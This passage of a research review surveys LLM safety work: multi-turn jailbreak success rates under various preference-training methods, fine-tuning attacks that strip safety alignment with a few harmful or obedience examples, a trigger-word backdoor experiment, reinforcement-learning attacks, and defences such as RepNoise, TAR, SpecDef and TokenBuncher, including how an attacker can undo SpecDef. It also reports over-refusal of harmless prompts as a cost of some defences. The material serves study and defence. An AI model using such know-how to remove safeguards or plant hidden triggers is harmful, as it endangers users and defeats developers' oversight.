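Suppose training made harmful continuations about 20 times less likely (Δ = 3), ε is 0.5 and *L* is zero. If the training examples cover 90% of the risk, the limit is 22% of *B*. If they cover 30%, it is 74%. If ε rises to 1.5, the formula doesn't guarantee any reduction, however good the coverage. The theorem states what would have to be true for single-turn training to protect a conversation, but it doesn't show that any real dataset meets those conditions, or that the trained model is safer than the original was in its own conversations.

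### Single-turn preference training tested in conversations

Li, Li and colleagues trained several models on the same 400 single-turn pairs, each with a safe and a rejected answer to a harmful request. They then tested them with seven multi-turn attacks, five of which adapted to the model's replies, and counted an attack as successful if any turn produced a harmful answer. The table shows averages across the seven attacks. W-DOOR is an alternative to DPO that gives some words in an answer more weight than others.

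| Training | Gemma-3-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 62.3% | 59.9% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 59.0% | 58.9% | 55.0% |
| W-DOOR | 53.1% | 59.3% | 49.9% |
| TRACE | 26.6% | 27.1% | 27.3% |

On replayed MHJ conversations, DPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate only from 68.0% to 62.0%. It also did little against single-turn attacks on the same model, where GCG's success rate fell from 18.6% to 15.4% and AutoDAN's rose from 2.5% to 6.8%. The result therefore doesn't clearly show a single-turn gain disappearing in conversation. The training set, at 400 pairs, may have been too small.

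TRACE used the same 400 pairs and roughly halved the average. It compares the original model with a copy that lacks the refusal direction. The difference between the two models' log-probabilities for a word, *r*, measures how closely that word is tied to refusal. TRACE then credits each word in the safe answer with part of what follows:

$$G_j = r_j + \lambda\, G_{j+1}$$

If "I", "cannot" and "help" have values of 0.2, 2.0 and 0.6, and λ is 0.5, their scores become 1.35, 2.3 and 0.6. This raises the weight of the opening "I" from a tenth of the weight of "cannot" to more than half. For rejected answers, the method is meant to suppress both the wording in the data and likely alternatives.

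Adding only this weighting to DPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average attack success rate (ASR) from 58.9% to 41.3%. The same single exchanges gave much better results when used differently, so the lack of conversations in the training data is not the whole problem. TRACE also raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts from 5.5% to 17.2%. A gentler setting reduced this to 12.2%, with an average ASR of 31.3%. The X-Teaming attack still succeeded against Qwen-3.5-9B on 77% of requests.

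The published multi-turn results for the original Qwen-3.5-27B are the same as those for the original Llama-3.1-8B on all seven measures, which is almost certainly a copying error. Several results for other methods also repeat across models. The table above omits Qwen-3.5-27B and those methods.

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), which introduced W-DOOR, likewise found that safety training had much less effect in conversations and that most methods did worse as turns were added. Models that resisted attacks in which the start of a harmful answer was supplied also tended to resist multi-turn attacks. This is possibly because a model's own earlier answer works like a very long supplied opening, though a correlation can't establish that. W-DOOR became more protective with more turns in this test, but it gave Llama-3.1-8B almost no protection in the later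 test.

### Preference training on whole conversations

Developers can apply preference training to conversations by pairing a preferred and a rejected reply to everything said so far, rather than to a single question. *MUSE* (2025) describes one way to collect such pairs, using an automated attacker that explores many branches of a conversation and records how often each leads to harm. The training data include the harmful answers at the end of successful attacks and replies from earlier turns whose risk passes a threshold. Each of these replies becomes the rejected answer, and the model's own safer rewrite becomes the preferred one. Including the earlier turns could teach a model to respond more safely before anyone makes the harmful request.

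Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of multi-turn DPO directly. They paired 11,200 successful attacks they had designed with safe answers from Llama3.1-405B as the preferred responses, and called the result Red Queen Guard. The harmful requests came from BeaverTails questions, but training used none of its answers or labels.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after multi-turn DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-70B | 37.9% | 1.3% |
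| Llama3.1-70B, with HH-RLHF pairs mixed in | 37.9% | 26.0% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 50.2% | 0.1% |

Scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same or improved slightly. The test conversations were new but used the same 40 scenarios as the training data. A model could therefore do well by recognising the scenario, so rates near zero are weak evidence of how it would respond to other attacks.

Adding 11,500 pairs from HH-RLHF to Red Queen Guard removed most of the benefit. Jiang and colleagues blame HH's reliance on crowdworkers' intuitions and a conflict between the aims of the two datasets, but neither explanation was tested separately. HH also contains helpfulness comparisons, which could teach a model to go along with a request that looks harmless. The experiment doesn't include a model trained on HH-RLHF alone, so it can't show whether HH data by themselves improve or reduce safety in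 conversations.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) provide an outside test of how well multi-turn DPO generalises in *TRACE*, a different method with the same name. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Red Queen Guard pairs, then attacked it with seven other multi-turn methods, using 120 harmful requests. Average ASR fell from 74.9% to 37.5%, but the benefit depended heavily on the attack. ASR fell from 45.0% to 9.2% under ActorAttack, but only from 86.7% to 80.0% under ICON. Multi-turn preference training therefore transfers to unfamiliar attacks, but protects against them far less reliably than against its own attack, where ASR was near zero.

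The same test included X-Guard, which uses supervised fine-tuning on multi-turn attacks, and STAIR, which has no multi-turn training data. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) taught a model to reason about a request before answering, then applied DPO to individual steps of that reasoning.

| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Training conversations | Average ASR, seven attacks | Harmless requests answered in full |
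|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| X-Guard | Multi-turn | 44.4% | 87.5% |
| Red Queen Guard | Multi-turn | 37.5% | 78.8% |
| STAIR | Single-turn | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE (Miah and colleagues) | Multi-turn | 14.5% | 93.3% |

The TRACE model in this table writes out its reasoning before each reply. It lists signs of manipulation in the conversation so far, scores a harmless and a harmful reading of the user's purpose, and then answers, gives limited help or refuses. Its training used supervised examples and reinforcement learning, not preference pairs. The training conversations came from five of the seven attacks. The model's average ASR was 12.5% on those five and 19.6% on the two left out of training, compared with 64.6% on the same two for the undefended model.

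That is a large improvement on unfamiliar attacks, and the model remained as willing to answer harmless requests as before. The same recipe lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 77.0% to 13.8%. The developers ran these tests on their own method, and Miah and colleagues note that an attacker who knew the format of the reasoning could try to manipulate it.

### The missing test of the standard preference datasets

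None of these results directly measures how well models trained on the usual harmlessness data withstand modern multi-turn attacks. Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming relied on hurried crowdworkers, and the Safe RLHF paper tested only single questions. A literature search found only one direct test of a Safe RLHF model, in which Pandit and colleagues recorded three failures in five conversations. With so few conversations, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The search found no larger test of a model trained mainly on BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF or HH preferences against expert or adaptive multi-turn attackers, though one may exist.

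STAIR is the nearest substitute. Its 50,000 training examples include 22,000 modified preference samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and its attack success rate of 31.4% is less than half that of the undefended model. This suggests that single-turn safety data can help in conversations. But the mixture also included 3,000 jailbreak examples and 25,000 general ones, and GPT-4o wrote the initial reasoning examples. STAIR fully answered only 53.1% of harmless requests, so part of its resistance probably comes from refusing too much.

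Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with plain DPO and with SACPO on the same 50,000 examples, but tested those two models only on single prompts. Running the seven multi-turn attacks on both models would separate the effect of the preference data from that of the reasoning. Retraining without the jailbreak examples would show what PKU-SafeRLHF's single exchanges contribute.

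## Undoing safety training by fine-tuning on BeaverTails

The attacks in the earlier sections leave the model's weights unchanged. An attacker who can fine-tune a model changes them directly, and a few harmful examples are often enough to undo its safety training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped build BeaverTails, propose that a language model behaves like a spring: safety training stretches it away from the behaviour it learned in pretraining, which uses far more data, and further fine-tuning lets it snap back. In their BeaverTails experiments, models given more safety training lost their safety faster when fine-tuned further, and ended up less safe.

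### How little data an attacker needs

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that safety training is fragile. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful examples from Anthropic's red-teaming data. They then gave each model 330 new harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that scored 5.

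| Harmful examples used | None | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples took five training steps for Llama-2-7B-Chat and cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The study has no matching results for models without safety training. But after 100 harmful examples, the original safety training could still have prevented harmful answers to at most 20% of requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and about 8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

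Screening the training data for harmful content would not have stopped every attack. Fine-tuning on ten examples that taught absolute obedience but contained nothing harmful raised the rate from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and to 72.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

A static test after fine-tuning can also miss the damage. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained a few trigger words, mixed with 100 refusals. The model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain requests, but to 63.3% of requests that included the trigger words.

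Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety, but less. After one pass through Alpaca, the public instruction data behind Alpaca-7B, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised the rate to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### More safe data, faster fall

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the pretrained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B models on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 BeaverTails examples labelled safe, and then on 100 to 2,000 labelled unsafe. They scored each copy's answers to held-out prompts with the Safe RLHF cost model and compared the averages.

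The copies trained on more safe data started out safer. A small amount of unsafe data then made their scores fall more steeply than those of the copies with less safe data, and they ended with worse scores. After the steep fall, the decline slowed. Ji and colleagues call the quick return towards pretrained behaviour *rebound*. They attribute the later slowdown to *resistance*, a model's tendency to keep its pretrained behaviour. They call the two together *elasticity*.

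The crossing of the lines is much more surprising than a steeper fall, which would make sense because a safer model has more safety to lose. If attack success rates crossed in the same way, the remaining share of the benefit from the additional safe data would be negative. However, the paper reports the BeaverTails results only as curves of mean cost, and a few very harmful answers can change a mean a lot. The experiment also had no copy of the model that skipped the safe stage, so it can't show how much of the whole gain survived.

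The effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' safety scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The same pattern appeared in TinyLlama, a small open model, as its pretraining increased from 2.0 to 2.5 to 3.0 trillion tokens of text. If this holds for much larger models, developers can't expect scale to make safety training harder to undo.

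The researchers found similar curves when they trained models, including one with 72 billion parameters, to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. Elasticity therefore doesn't seem specific to safety.

They tested resistance separately. During one round of fine-tuning, they saved a model at three points and had each saved version write answers. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training loss was lower for later versions trained on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, though on BeaverTails the gap ranged from only 0.0007 to 0.0432. Because the two directions used different texts, the earlier versions' answers may have been more predictable, which would lower the loss without making the model easier to return to its earlier state.

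### Elasticity as a theorem about compression

The theory relies on the fact that a model that predicts a dataset well can compress it into fewer bits. An ideal code needs three bits to store a token if the model gives it a probability of 1/8, but only one bit if the probability is 1/2.

Suppose a model learns from a large pretraining dataset *D₁*, a small safety dataset *D₂* and an even smaller later dataset *D₃*, which is the disturbance. Let *f₁* and *f₂* measure how well the model fits the first two. With *k* = |*D₁*|/|*D₂*| and *l* = |*D₃*|/|*D₂*|, Theorem 3.2 states that

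$$\frac{df_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{df_1}{dl}\right)$$

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". The disturbance changes the fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to its size. With a million pretraining texts and a thousand safe answers, *k* is 1,000. If we ignore the constant, a disturbance that changes the fit to the pretraining text by 0.002 bits per token changes the fit to the safe answers by 2 bits. A loss of 2 bits makes each token of a safe answer four times less likely on average, while a change of 0.002 bits would be hard to notice.

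Two springs joined end to end behave the same way. The same force acts on both, and the softer one stretches more. Pretraining data is like the stiff spring, and safety data is like the soft one.

But the spring comparison predicts the opposite of the BeaverTails result. More safe data should make a stiffer spring, which moves less under the same force, yet in the experiment the models with more safe data changed more. The theorem can explain why safety is more fragile than general language ability, but not why additional safe training should make safety fall faster.

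Its assumptions also differ from the experiment in several ways.

| Assumption in the theorem | BeaverTails experiment |
|---|---|
| The model learns all three datasets together | It learned them one after another |
| The disturbance is much smaller than the safety data | Unsafe data ranged from a hundredth of the safe data to twice as much |
| The three datasets are independent of one another | The unsafe answers were chosen as the opposite of the safe ones |
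| Answer probabilities in each dataset follow the same heavy-tailed curve, a Pareto distribution | Ji and colleagues say the true shape still needs measuring |
| The model reproduces the combined data exactly, up to a certain length | A real model only approximates it |

There is also a problem with the direction of the change. Ji and colleagues conclude that a disturbance worsens both fits, but they describe a smaller value of their measure as a better fit, while their formula makes a larger value better. Let *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃* be the probabilities that the three datasets give to an answer, rescaled so that each averages 1. The model gives that answer a probability proportional to (*kx₁* + *x₂* + *lx₃*)/(*k* + 1 + *l*), and *f₁* and *f₂* are the averages of *x₁* and *x₂* times the logarithm of this fraction. For a very small disturbance, differentiating gives

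$$k\,\frac{df_1}{dl} + \frac{df_2}{dl} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{x_3\,(k x_1 + x_2)}{k x_1 + x_2}\right] - 1 = 0$$

The inverse proportion holds, but the two fits move in opposite directions. If the disturbance resembles the pretraining text, the fit to the safety data gets worse and the fit to the pretraining text improves slightly. Elasticity would suggest this for unsafe answers of the kind a pretrained model already gives. But if the disturbance is unrelated to both datasets, as the theorem assumes, the fit to the safety data improves a little. The theorem therefore does not explain why unrelated, harmless data weakens safety, as Qi and colleagues found.

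### Later tests of rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the two-stage experiment on newer models, using unsafe BeaverTails answers in the second stage and a different safety classifier to judge the results. Safety again collapsed quickly, but the models returned to about their starting level no matter how long the safe stage had lasted. This supports rebound, but not the finding that more safe training leaves a model worse off.

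Their theory also offers a reason for the fall. At each point in an answer, let *s* be the chance that the answer will turn out safe. Let *pᵢ* be the probability of each possible next token among safe answers, and *qⱼ* the same among unsafe ones. In the simplest version, which ignores similarities between tokens and contexts, the rebound force is

$$F = -s\sum_i p_i^2 + (1-s)\sum_j q_j^2$$

and a negative value pushes the model away from safety. Suppose *s* is 0.9 and unsafe answers have ten equally likely next tokens. If all safe answers continue with the same token, the force is −0.89. If they have ten equally likely continuations, it is only −0.08. A model that has learned one stock refusal should therefore lose it faster than a model that has learned many.

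Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in varied styles. Among equally safe models, those trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the second stage used harmless Alpaca data. They say only that this is consistent with their theory, because they couldn't measure the force itself in a full-sized model.

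Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) also varied the amount of safety training in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further supervised training on refusals, then fine-tuned all the weights on Alpaca. The larger refusal set was based on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows ASR on plain harmful requests.

| Additional safety examples | Llama: before → after 100 → after 5,000 Alpaca examples | Qwen: before → after 100 → after 5,000 |
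|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% → 75.4% → 71.2% | 7.3% → 63.6% → 57.9% |
| 256 | 0% → 85.7% → 74.8% | 0% → 72.4% → 69.4% |
| 10,000 | 0% → 59.6% → 67.6% | 0% → 67.5% → 57.6% |

Adding 256 safety examples brought both models to 0% ASR but left them less safe after fine-tuning than the versions without those examples. This resembles the crossing lines in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. But the versions with 10,000 examples lost less safety than those with 256, on both models and with both Dolly and Alpaca, so more safety data doesn't always make the loss worse. The two studies used different starting models and different second-stage data, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

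The collapse doesn't seem to erase what the models learned. Guo and colleagues brought ASR back to 0% with ten safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. Supplying an apology as the start of the answer lowered ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama version trained with 10,000 safety examples, which fits shallow alignment. Huang and colleagues likewise found that models relearned safety faster after a longer first stage of safety training, even when their measured safety had returned to its starting level in between.

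### The missing evidence on RLHF

The safe stage in all three studies was mainly supervised training on good answers. Ji and colleagues used DPO only to reverse the training, and only on film reviews. The BeaverTails result is therefore not direct evidence about safety-constrained preference training, even though the data and the cost model come from work on it. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) recommends RLHF for this research but notes that it needs far more computing power than supervised training, which probably partly explains the lack of direct evidence.

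Guo and colleagues list DPO among the methods they studied, but the added safety training in the table above was supervised, and they didn't test RLHF. Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety collapsed after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, so RLHF doesn't prevent the problem. But without a supervised version of the same model under the same attack, we can't tell whether RLHF slowed the collapse.

A literature search found no study that fine-tuned Alpaca-7B and a Beaver model on the same unsafe data. Such a study would test whether a limit on average cost has any lasting effect.

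### How much of the loss comes from poor settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that badly chosen training settings often cause the loss of safety blamed on harmless data. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each step. Large steps based on few examples can move a model far from where it started. Qi and colleagues had already found in 2023 that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety more.

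Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with many combinations of settings. The best combination lowered the attack success rate (ASR), measured by a keyword rule, from 15.96% to 4.62%. The model's score for following instructions also rose slightly, so it hadn't stayed safe merely by learning less. On Alpaca, better settings lowered ASR from 18.46% to 8.08%. Training on ORCA, another harmless instruction dataset, caused almost no loss of safety.

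The improvement was much smaller on WildJailbreak, which includes jailbreak prompts.

| Model fine-tuned on Dolly | AdvBench, ordinary → best settings | WildJailbreak, ordinary → best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 15.96% → 4.62% | 57.50% → 48.85% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.46% → 13.27% | 83.10% → 66.70% |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.04% → 18.27% | 79.95% → 65.65% |

Better settings cut the attack success rate by 63% to 79% on plain requests but by only 15% to 20% on WildJailbreak. A developer who checked only AdvBench would overestimate how much safety the better settings preserved. Some of the remaining failures may have existed before fine-tuning, since the paper gives no WildJailbreak results for the original models. With the better settings, all three models also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, by about 5 to 9 percentage points.

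Guo and colleagues' results partly support the argument about settings. Fine-tuning Llama on their 100 Alpaca examples lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. A hundred harmless examples shouldn't do that much damage, which suggests the training was too aggressive. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, MMLU stayed at 68.2% and ASR was only 2.4%. But ASR with LoRA reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples, so gentler training delayed the loss of safety but didn't prevent it.

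Kim and colleagues also added random noise to a model's weights, which destroyed its safety well before its general ability. There is no reason to expect random noise to push a model towards its pretrained behaviour, so this is evidence for a simpler explanation than elasticity. Refusals may depend on a narrow range of weights, so that any large enough change can break them.

None of this protects an open-weight model from a deliberate attacker, who can choose whatever settings remove its safety most effectively.

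### Which harmless examples do the most damage

In April 2026, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues extended elasticity from whole datasets to single training examples in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They measured the size of each example's gradient, which shows how strongly training on that example would change the model's weights. They made three sets of 3,000 examples from the 15,000 in Dolly and fine-tuned two safety-trained models on each set.

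| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B, ASR | Llama-3.1-8B, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Bach and colleagues suggest that training on examples with large gradients undoes changes made by safety training. After training on those examples, both models gave answers closer to those of their pretrained versions, and further from those of their safety-trained versions, than after training on the median set. This shift is better evidence of a return to pretrained behaviour than a rise in ASR, because a model can become less safe without becoming more like its pretrained version.

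A less dramatic possibility is that training on the examples with the largest gradients changes the style of the model's answers and weakens refusals along with it. These examples often had very short answers, as in classification questions, while a safety-trained model normally writes at length. Large steps can't be the whole cause, since capping the size of each gradient lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average ASR over a series of four tasks only from 36.7% to 31.2%.

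Choosing fine-tuning examples carefully also gives only limited protection. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their three Llama versions on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, ASR still reached 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. A different selection method left the version with 10,000 safety examples slightly less safe than random selection did.

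Bach and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing each example's gradient with the direction from the safety-trained weights back to the pretrained ones, using only the weights that safety training had changed most. In one part of Qwen2.5-7B's final layer, the average similarity was 0.119 for examples with large gradients and 0.104 for those near the median (1 means the same direction). The middle layers showed no meaningful difference. Bach and colleagues describe these results as preliminary support for elasticity.

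## Defences meant to keep safety through fine-tuning

Safety training is easy to undo, so researchers have tried to make its effects last longer. Some defences prepare a model before anyone else fine-tunes it, while others change what happens during or after fine-tuning. How much a defence can do depends on what the developer still controls.

### What the developer still controls

A developer that releases a model's weights can protect the model only before release. Afterwards, an attacker chooses the data, the training method and how the finished model runs, and can remove any filter or added component. A developer that offers fine-tuning as a hosted service is in a much stronger position, because it trains the model, keeps the weights and answers the requests itself. A malicious customer controls only the training examples and the later prompts.

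Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, divide defences by stage. Some harden the model before the developer has seen the customer's data. Others change the fine-tuning itself, for instance by giving suspicious examples less weight, and a third group repairs the model afterwards. Only hardening can protect open weights, because an attacker training a downloaded model would leave out the safer training procedure and the repair.

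### RepNoise and TAR

RepNoise and TAR, both from 2024, are early attempts to protect open-weight models against harmful fine-tuning. RepNoise (representation noising) pushes the model's internal activity on harmful questions and answers towards random noise, to remove the information that later harmful training would build on. TAR (tampering attack resistance) repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the safeguards survive the simulation.

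In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the published models from both projects. Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise. The attack used 6,000 examples from the BeaverTails training data. At regular intervals, the model answered 64 BeaverTails test questions. A run ended when a classifier marked more than 60% of the answers harmful or when the model's perplexity doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a sharp rise suggests that the model has stopped working.

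The table shows the average number of training steps needed to pass 60%, at three of the five step sizes tested.

| Size of each training step | Llama-3.1-8B, no added defence | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 293 | Not reached; 9.8% harmful at the end | Not reached; 58.1% harmful at the end |
| Middle | 76 | 143 | 76 |
| Largest | 40 | 63 | 46 |

RepNoise causes only a short delay when an attacker chooses larger steps, so an evaluator who tried only the smallest ones would wrongly conclude that it works very well. TAR's result with the smallest steps shows a weakness of the 60% rule, which counts a model as having resisted even if it answers 58% of harmful questions harmfully. Small differences in the table mean little because the undefended model may not be the exact version that the defences started from.

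The number of fine-tuning steps a defence withstands can make it sound stronger than it is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. *TamperBench* (2026) argues that defences are difficult to compare because studies use different attacks, measures and assumptions about the attacker. It tests 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks.

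### A limit on slowing harmful training

Rosati and colleagues also asked how far any defence could slow harmful training. The safe size of a training step depends on how sharply the loss curves. If *L* measures the sharpest curvature, θ₀ is the starting point, θ* is the attacker's goal and ε is the acceptable remaining error, then the best method that uses only gradients needs about

$$k \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

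steps in the simplest case. Making the curvature 10,000 times sharper raises this number about 100-fold.

The SpecDef method sharpens the curvature without changing the model's answers. It multiplies the strongest effects of some layers by a large factor and adds layers that cancel the change. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 2 × 1. Replacing this with 2,000 × 0.001 gives the same result. But if training adds 0.001 to the second number, the original product rises to 2.002, while the new one doubles to 4. Because of this sensitivity, training steps large enough to teach the model anything also break it.

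SpecDef makes a model break under harmful training rather than keeping it safe and fluent. Rosati and colleagues count this as success because an attacker wants a working model. Their classifier can mistake repetitive nonsense for harmful text, so they need the model's perplexity on ordinary text to interpret the harm scores. A high harm score with normal perplexity means the attack succeeded, while a high score with doubled perplexity suggests a broken model, though some of its harmful answers may still be useful.

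With a factor of one million, all three runs at every step size broke by the first check, and the classifier marked only 2% to 4% of answers as harmful. With a factor of 10,000, the runs broke less reliably, and at most step sizes only some of them did. The average share of harmful answers was often about 28%, with a standard deviation of about 43 points, as would happen if one of the three runs was very harmful and the other two were not.

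This protection has a high price, because SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning too. An informed attacker can also undo it. If *M* is the largest stretching factor in a model with *n* layers, the attacker can spread that factor over *k* layers in place of each original one:

$$M \;\longrightarrow\; M^{1/k}, \qquad \text{using at most } (k-1)\,n \text{ extra layers}$$

A factor of one million falls to 1,000 when *k* is 2 and to 100 when *k* is 3. The defender can raise the factor greatly, but the attacker's work grows only in proportion to the number of added layers. In a test on a small model, undoing the defence required a model about four to ten times larger than the defended one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that this would deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state.

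Under certain assumptions about the network and its inputs, the limit covers any defence that works by slowing harmful training, but not defences that leave the model without the knowledge an attacker wants. In a separate test on dangerous biology, a model trained from the start on filtered text took 126 steps to pass 60% accuracy at the largest step size, compared with 66 for TAR. The two had different base models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

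### When the attacker uses reinforcement learning

Most hardening methods are designed to resist supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model to copy harmful answers. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these defences can fail against reinforcement learning. As in RLHF, the model learns from scores for its own answers, so the attacker needs only harmful questions and a program that scores how harmful each answer is. Because the model keeps producing new answers, a defence designed to block one route to harm may not block another.

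Reinforcement learning also did less damage to the model's abilities. After the most harmful supervised attack on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its score on a set of school maths problems fell from 89.4% to 49.4%. After reinforcement learning, the score was 89.2%, and the model gave slightly more harmful answers.

TokenBuncher tries to remove the variety that reinforcement learning depends on. In a common form of the method, the model writes several answers to each question, and each answer's influence on training is

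$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where *Rᵢ* is its score, *R̄* is the average score for answers to that question, and σ_R is their standard deviation. If three refusals score 0 and a harmful answer scores 1, the harmful answer gets a value of 1.73 and becomes more likely. If all four answers are the same refusal, training has nothing to prefer. Feng and colleagues prove that the training signal is at most a constant times the square root of the model's entropy, which measures its uncertainty about the next token. Cutting entropy to a hundredth therefore lowers that ceiling to a tenth.

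The defence uses reinforcement learning to reward low entropy on harmful questions. It also spreads a little random probability over tokens the model would otherwise almost never choose. If an attacker pushes the model away from its refusal, this noise grows and the answers tend to turn into nonsense.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after one of the four reinforcement-learning attacks. Booster, another hardening method, simulates a harmful update and makes the model less sensitive to it.

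| Defence | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | Harmless XSTest questions answered before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.75% → 45.00% | 5.75% → 78.59% | 98.4% |
| RepNoise | 6.00% → 48.50% | 1.92% → 75.40% | 44.4% |
| Booster | 0.50% → 38.25% | 0.00% → 57.19% | 75.6% |
| TokenBuncher | 0.00% → 0.75% | 0.00% → 0.32% | 96.0% |

RepNoise gave almost no protection here and made the model refuse more than half of the harmless questions before any attack. TokenBuncher kept the share of harmful answers below 2% on all three models in the main experiment, and attempts to restore variety to the answers raised it to at most 3.12%. The defence also survived later preference training, with a harmful share of 0% on HarmBench and 0.32% on StrongREJECT after DPO on HH-RLHF followed by the attack.

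TokenBuncher defends against reinforcement learning, but an attacker with the weights can use supervised fine-tuning instead, or start with it. For mixed attacks, Feng and colleagues propose combining TokenBuncher with a defence against supervised training. TokenBuncher's low scores are therefore not evidence that a released model would resist every kind of harmful fine-tuning.

### Defences for hosted services

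A hosted service can intervene while it trains the customer's model. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compare two gradients at each step, one from the customer's data and one from trusted safety examples. If they conflict, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of the customer's gradient:

$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

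SafeGrad removes the part of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient, and the model still learns from the rest. If the customer's gradient is (3, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). Averaged over five mixtures of harmful and harmless data, 49.36% of Gemma-3-4B's answers were harmful without a defence and 4.02% with SafeGrad. Accuracy on the customer's task fell by only about half a percentage point.

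Hu and colleagues instead give each customer example its own weight. Their Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS) lowers the weight of examples that are hard to fit while the model is also learning from safe answers. Harmful answers should conflict with the safe ones and so lose influence.

Two defences from autumn 2026 work at opposite ends of the fine-tuning process. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Marican and colleagues, September 2026) describes VaccineBooster, which hardens the model before the customer's data arrives. It combines Booster with Vaccine, a method that disturbs the model's internal activity during safety training so that the model learns to stay safe when that activity later shifts.

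| Defence on Llama-2-7B | Refusals before the attack | Refusals after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 100% | 20% |
| Vaccine alone | 100% | 30% |
| Booster alone | 100% | 50% |

Each of these percentages comes from a single run of ten questions. Two refusals in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and a second run of VaccineBooster gave 40%. Akram and colleagues acknowledge that the differences aren't statistically significant. They also didn't attack an undefended model, so their study can't show whether any of the three defences helped.

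SLDR, from October, repairs the model after fine-tuning. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that strengthening some layers made a model refuse more, while strengthening others made it refuse less. They choose the layer with the strongest effect in each direction and train a small add-on for those two layers, using 100 harmful requests with safe answers. For each new request, SLDR compares the model's internal activity with its activity on known harmful and harmless requests, and turns on the add-on only if the activity is closer to that for the harmful ones.

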